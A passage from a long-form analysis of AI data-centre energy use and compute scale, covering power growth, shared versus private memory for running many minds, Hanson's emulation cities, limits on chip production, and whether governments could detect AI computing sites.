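That agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. For sites to stop growing, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 3.3 each year, or companies would have to want less computing.

Part of the gain goes into larger training runs. Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute by the growth in chip efficiency and in the length of each run. It concluded that the power for the largest run would rise by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Runs have lengthened by about 40 per cent a year, which has slowed the growth in power, but beyond nine months it makes more sense to wait for better methods and chips. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that point around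 2027, after which they can only add processors.

The rest goes to users. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026 (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the energy used per AI task is falling faster than for any other technology on record. The agency still expects AI data centres to use three times as much electricity by 2030, because more people are using AI and agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need more computing than chatbots.

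### Why the machines gather in one place

For one user at 20 tokens a second, the reference language model needs about 490 watts to read its parameters, 5 watts for arithmetic and 8 watts to read the cache of a long conversation. If 100 users share each reading of the parameters, the total falls from about 500 watts per user to 18. Sharing also reduces the number of processors, since 100 private machines would need 400 Rubin processors, while a shared system could hold the parameters and all 100 caches in 10. Private machines would also sit idle whenever their owners were asleep or busy.

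Processors used for training are kept close together for a different reason. They work in steps and have to combine their results before the next step can begin, so thousands of unconnected computers with the same total speed couldn't train the same model. Fast links between sites can make closeness less necessary, and Google has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Those sites would still be very large, and Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

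### A million minds

Running a million minds, each with the brain-sized workload of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 100 terabytes, would require 10²¹ FLOP/s in total.

| Efficiency | Power for the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Rubin today (10¹³ FLOP/J) | 100 megawatts |
| Estimated CMOS limit at 4 bits (4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/J) | 0.2 megawatts |
| Landauer limit with ten erasures (3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J) | 33 watts |

At 16 bits, the CMOS figure would be 3.4 megawatts. Today the job would take about 57,000 Rubin processors in 800 racks, and the whole site would need 140 to 250 megawatts. Several existing sites are larger than that.

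If every mind stores its own 100 terabytes of memory, the total is 100 million terabytes, which would fill 4.8 million Rubin racks. Packed together without gaps, those racks would form a cube 200 metres wide. Reading the memory would take 24 gigawatts, 240 times the power needed for the arithmetic. Bare flash chips could hold the same data in about one cubic metre of silicon, but they are too slow to run the minds at human speed.

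If the million minds were copies of a single one, they could share one set of stored values, which would fill five racks. The 800 racks needed for the arithmetic would then have room for that set and for 16 gigabytes of private memory per copy. At Byrnes's figure of 100 bits of permanent learning a second, each copy would take 40 years to fill its private memory.

The copies would also have to work in step, so that all of them could use each value when it was read from memory. If each copy read the shared values separately, the limit would be reading speed instead of storage, and the machine would need 630,000 racks.

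| Arrangement | Rubin racks | Power for reading memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every mind has its own values | 4.8 million | 24 gigawatts |
| Copies share values but read them separately | 630,000 | 24 gigawatts |
| Copies share values and readings | 800 | About 4 megawatts |

The last row leaves out the data moving between racks, which could be considerable. Still, sharing cuts the number of racks by a factor of 6,000, whereas the largest improvement on any memory maker's roadmap is about tenfold.

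Whether minds could share this much storage depends on how they learn. Copies of a language model can share its fixed parameters indefinitely. But if learning changes a large part of a brain's synapses over a few years, copies of one person would gradually need separate storage, unless a program could record only the differences compactly. A million emulations of different people would need the 4.8 million racks from the start.

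### Hot cities and the sum of human thought

In *A Future Of Pipes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) expects computers to fill whole cities. He thinks that in an economy run by brain emulations, most emulations would live in a few tall, hot and very dense cities. When a city doubles in size today, output per person rises by about 10 per cent, but traffic gets worse. Emulations could meet by exchanging data, so they would keep the productivity gain and avoid most of the traffic. He expects a typical emulation to think roughly a thousand times faster than a human. Two such emulations would notice a delay in communication if they were much more than 30 kilometres apart.

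According to *Infrastructure*, a chapter from Hanson's work on emulations, expensive space in the centre of such a city would lead builders to go higher and deeper, and to choose denser computers even at a higher price per operation. In this account, crowding creates the demand for compact hardware.

Hanson assumes that future computers will be reversible, so that the heat from each operation is proportional to speed. If N processors run at speed s, they do N × s operations per second and cost

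C = pN + qNs²,

where p is the price of a processor and the space it occupies, and q covers energy and cooling. The cost per operation is therefore p/s + qs. It is lowest when p = qs², which means that half the money goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. From this he infers that pipes would fill about half the city, although equal spending needn't mean equal volume.

He also argues that cooling wouldn't limit the city's size, because branching pipes take up a share of the volume that grows only with the logarithm of that volume. This can't hold indefinitely, because a bigger city needs faster flow through its surface and eventually more pressure. But energy supply would limit the city's size long before cooling did. A cube one kilometre wide with the power density of a Rubin rack, half of it water that warms by 10 degrees, would need a flow of only about 6 metres a second, but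 it would use 120 terawatts, roughly six times humanity's total energy use.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimated that all human thought so far amounts to 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A rough check supports this. About 100 billion people have lived, and at 50 years each and 10¹⁵ operations per second they would have performed 1.5×10³⁵. All the AI chips delivered by late 2025, equivalent to about 15 million H100s by Epoch AI's count, would take more than 300,000 years to perform that many operations. A one-gigawatt machine would take a thousand years at the CMOS limit and about two months at the Landauer limit. Bostrom was interested in civilisations that might simulate their own ancestors, and such a civilisation could use almost any amount of computing, however compact its machines.

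### When would installations shrink?

A site's power use falls if demand for computing grows more slowly than efficiency, which currently improves by 40 per cent a year. Something close to this happened in the 2010s, when companies moved their programs from inefficient server rooms to large, well-run data centres. Digital services grew quickly, but their electricity use rose much less. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, doubts that AI can repeat this, because AI companies already use efficient data centres.

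Demand could still level off. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects people to use hundreds of millions of AI systems with stable goals, personalities and general intelligence by the early 2030s, and possibly billions by 2050. He thinks people's interest and comfort will limit the number more than computing will. The most common kinds would probably be companions and personal assistants, and each person can only talk to a limited number of those.

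Suppose all 8 billion people spoke to the reference language model for two hours a day. About 670 million conversations would be running at any moment, and at 18 watts each, their processors would need 12 gigawatts. Processors account for about 40 per cent of the power used in AI data centres, so the total would be 30 gigawatts, the same as the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Ten more years of efficiency gains at the present rate would cut that to one gigawatt, the capacity of a single large site.

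But much of the demand doesn't depend on the number of people. Shiller makes an exception for AI workers and the inhabitants of simulations, who could come to far outnumber humans. AI agents already work without anyone watching. In a year, the capacity of the world's AI hardware to run agents grew 4.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The capacity to run agents per unit of computing power nearly doubled, and companies still bought far more hardware.

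Some machines have to be small because they work where a connection is slow, expensive or unreliable. A robot that catches a falling glass can't wait for a distant server, and a hospital may not want records to leave the building. Compact memory and efficient chips matter most for these devices. The devices won't necessarily replace data centres, because developers still have to train the models somewhere. Shiller expects robots to be a small minority of AI systems, with most of the rest running on servers.

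Shortages mostly stop sites from growing, so they are a poor reason to expect smaller ones. The IEA lists gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and grid connections among the current bottlenecks. In 2024 Epoch AI named high-bandwidth memory production and chip packaging as the main constraints on chip supply, but expected power to limit training first. The largest power plant in the United States produces about 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky notes that a leading training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. A company with a fixed supply of power would probably install more efficient chips and do more computing in the same place. If it needed more power, it would link sites in several regions. Land is even less of a constraint, because these sites leave much of it empty.

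### How far could production grow?

Training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of AI chips, which can't continue for long. If a training run used 2 per cent of the world's AI computing today, and that share doubled every year, a run would need all of it in less than six years. Leading developers have been able to outgrow the supply because other companies own much of the hardware. Epoch AI points out that once these developers have taken a large share of it, their growth will depend on total production.

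In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far chip production could rise before reaching physical limits. It put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and suggested that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then increase humanity's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could power about five orders of magnitude more chips at today's efficiency, and collecting all the sun's light in space would add another nine.

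AI has already used part of the first step, since the 30 gigawatts installed by the end of 2025 would take 0.8 per cent of the world's electricity if they ran constantly. The second step would multiply humanity's energy use of about 20 terawatts by 3,000, to more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Forethought's five orders of magnitude are therefore an upper limit that no real economy would come near, but growth of even two orders of magnitude would mean thousands of gigawatts.

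Construction may matter sooner than either limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI systems that speed up AI research. In one scenario, software alone would take AI from human-level ability to far beyond it in 11.8 years, but the higher level needs 100 times as much computing. The computing that power stations and data centres can support grows by 28 per cent a year. Headroom is the ratio of available to needed computing when software reaches human level.

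| Headroom | Human level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | On time | On time, after 11.8 years |
| 2 times | On time | After about 15.6 years |
| 0.75 times | About a year late | About 19.6 years after the original date for human level |

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast. The assumed growth rate is much lower than the present one. At 2.5 times a year, infrastructure with a headroom of 2 would be ready for the second level in a little over four years, long before the software. Replacing old chips with new ones in the same buildings, at the same power, would alone add about 40 per cent to computing capacity each year. Better chips could therefore shorten such a delay even without new sites.

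### What compactness changes in AI forecasts

Copying a finished AI system to another machine takes minutes or hours, while building a gigawatt site takes about two years. For the first year or two, the number of copies therefore depends mostly on existing hardware. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) estimated that number by dividing the world's computing capacity, a few times 10²⁰ FLOP/s or somewhat more, by 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of published estimates for a brain. The result was a few hundred to a thousand or so extra minds, about as many as a large company could hire.

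AI chips alone provided about 1.5×10²² FLOP/s by late 2025, enough to run 15,000 minds at Grace's median or 15 million at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. But if each H100-equivalent comes with the H100's 80 gigabytes of fast memory, those chips could hold only 12,000 separate minds of 100 terabytes each. A forecast based only on operations could therefore be more than a thousand times too high.

The memory limit hardly applies to copies of a language model. If the parameters took up a fifth of the same memory, the rest could hold the caches for about 60 million simultaneous long conversations with the reference model. The largest site of November 2026 alone could hold about 6 million. A developer wouldn't control all the world's chips, but the cluster that trained a model could start running millions of copies as soon as training ended. If a human-level system needed only a gaming computer, as Byrnes thinks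 possible, suitable hardware would also include machines in homes and offices worldwide.

The size of installations also affects whether outsiders can tell how much computing exists. Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements, and has estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. Its *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 this work covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. The rest is still uncounted, and some of it is presumably in smaller buildings.

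Satellites can find large AI sites by their cooling equipment, substations and size, which all depend on how much power the sites use. Denser racks therefore wouldn't hide a 100-megawatt site, but chips that did the same work with less power could. If efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, work that needs 100 megawatts today would need one megawatt in about 14 years. That is the load of a small factory, and the computers would fit in a single room. The largest sites would probably still be easy to see, but a government that wanted to limit a particular capability would have to look for much smaller ones. Counting chips as they leave the few factories that can make them might work better.
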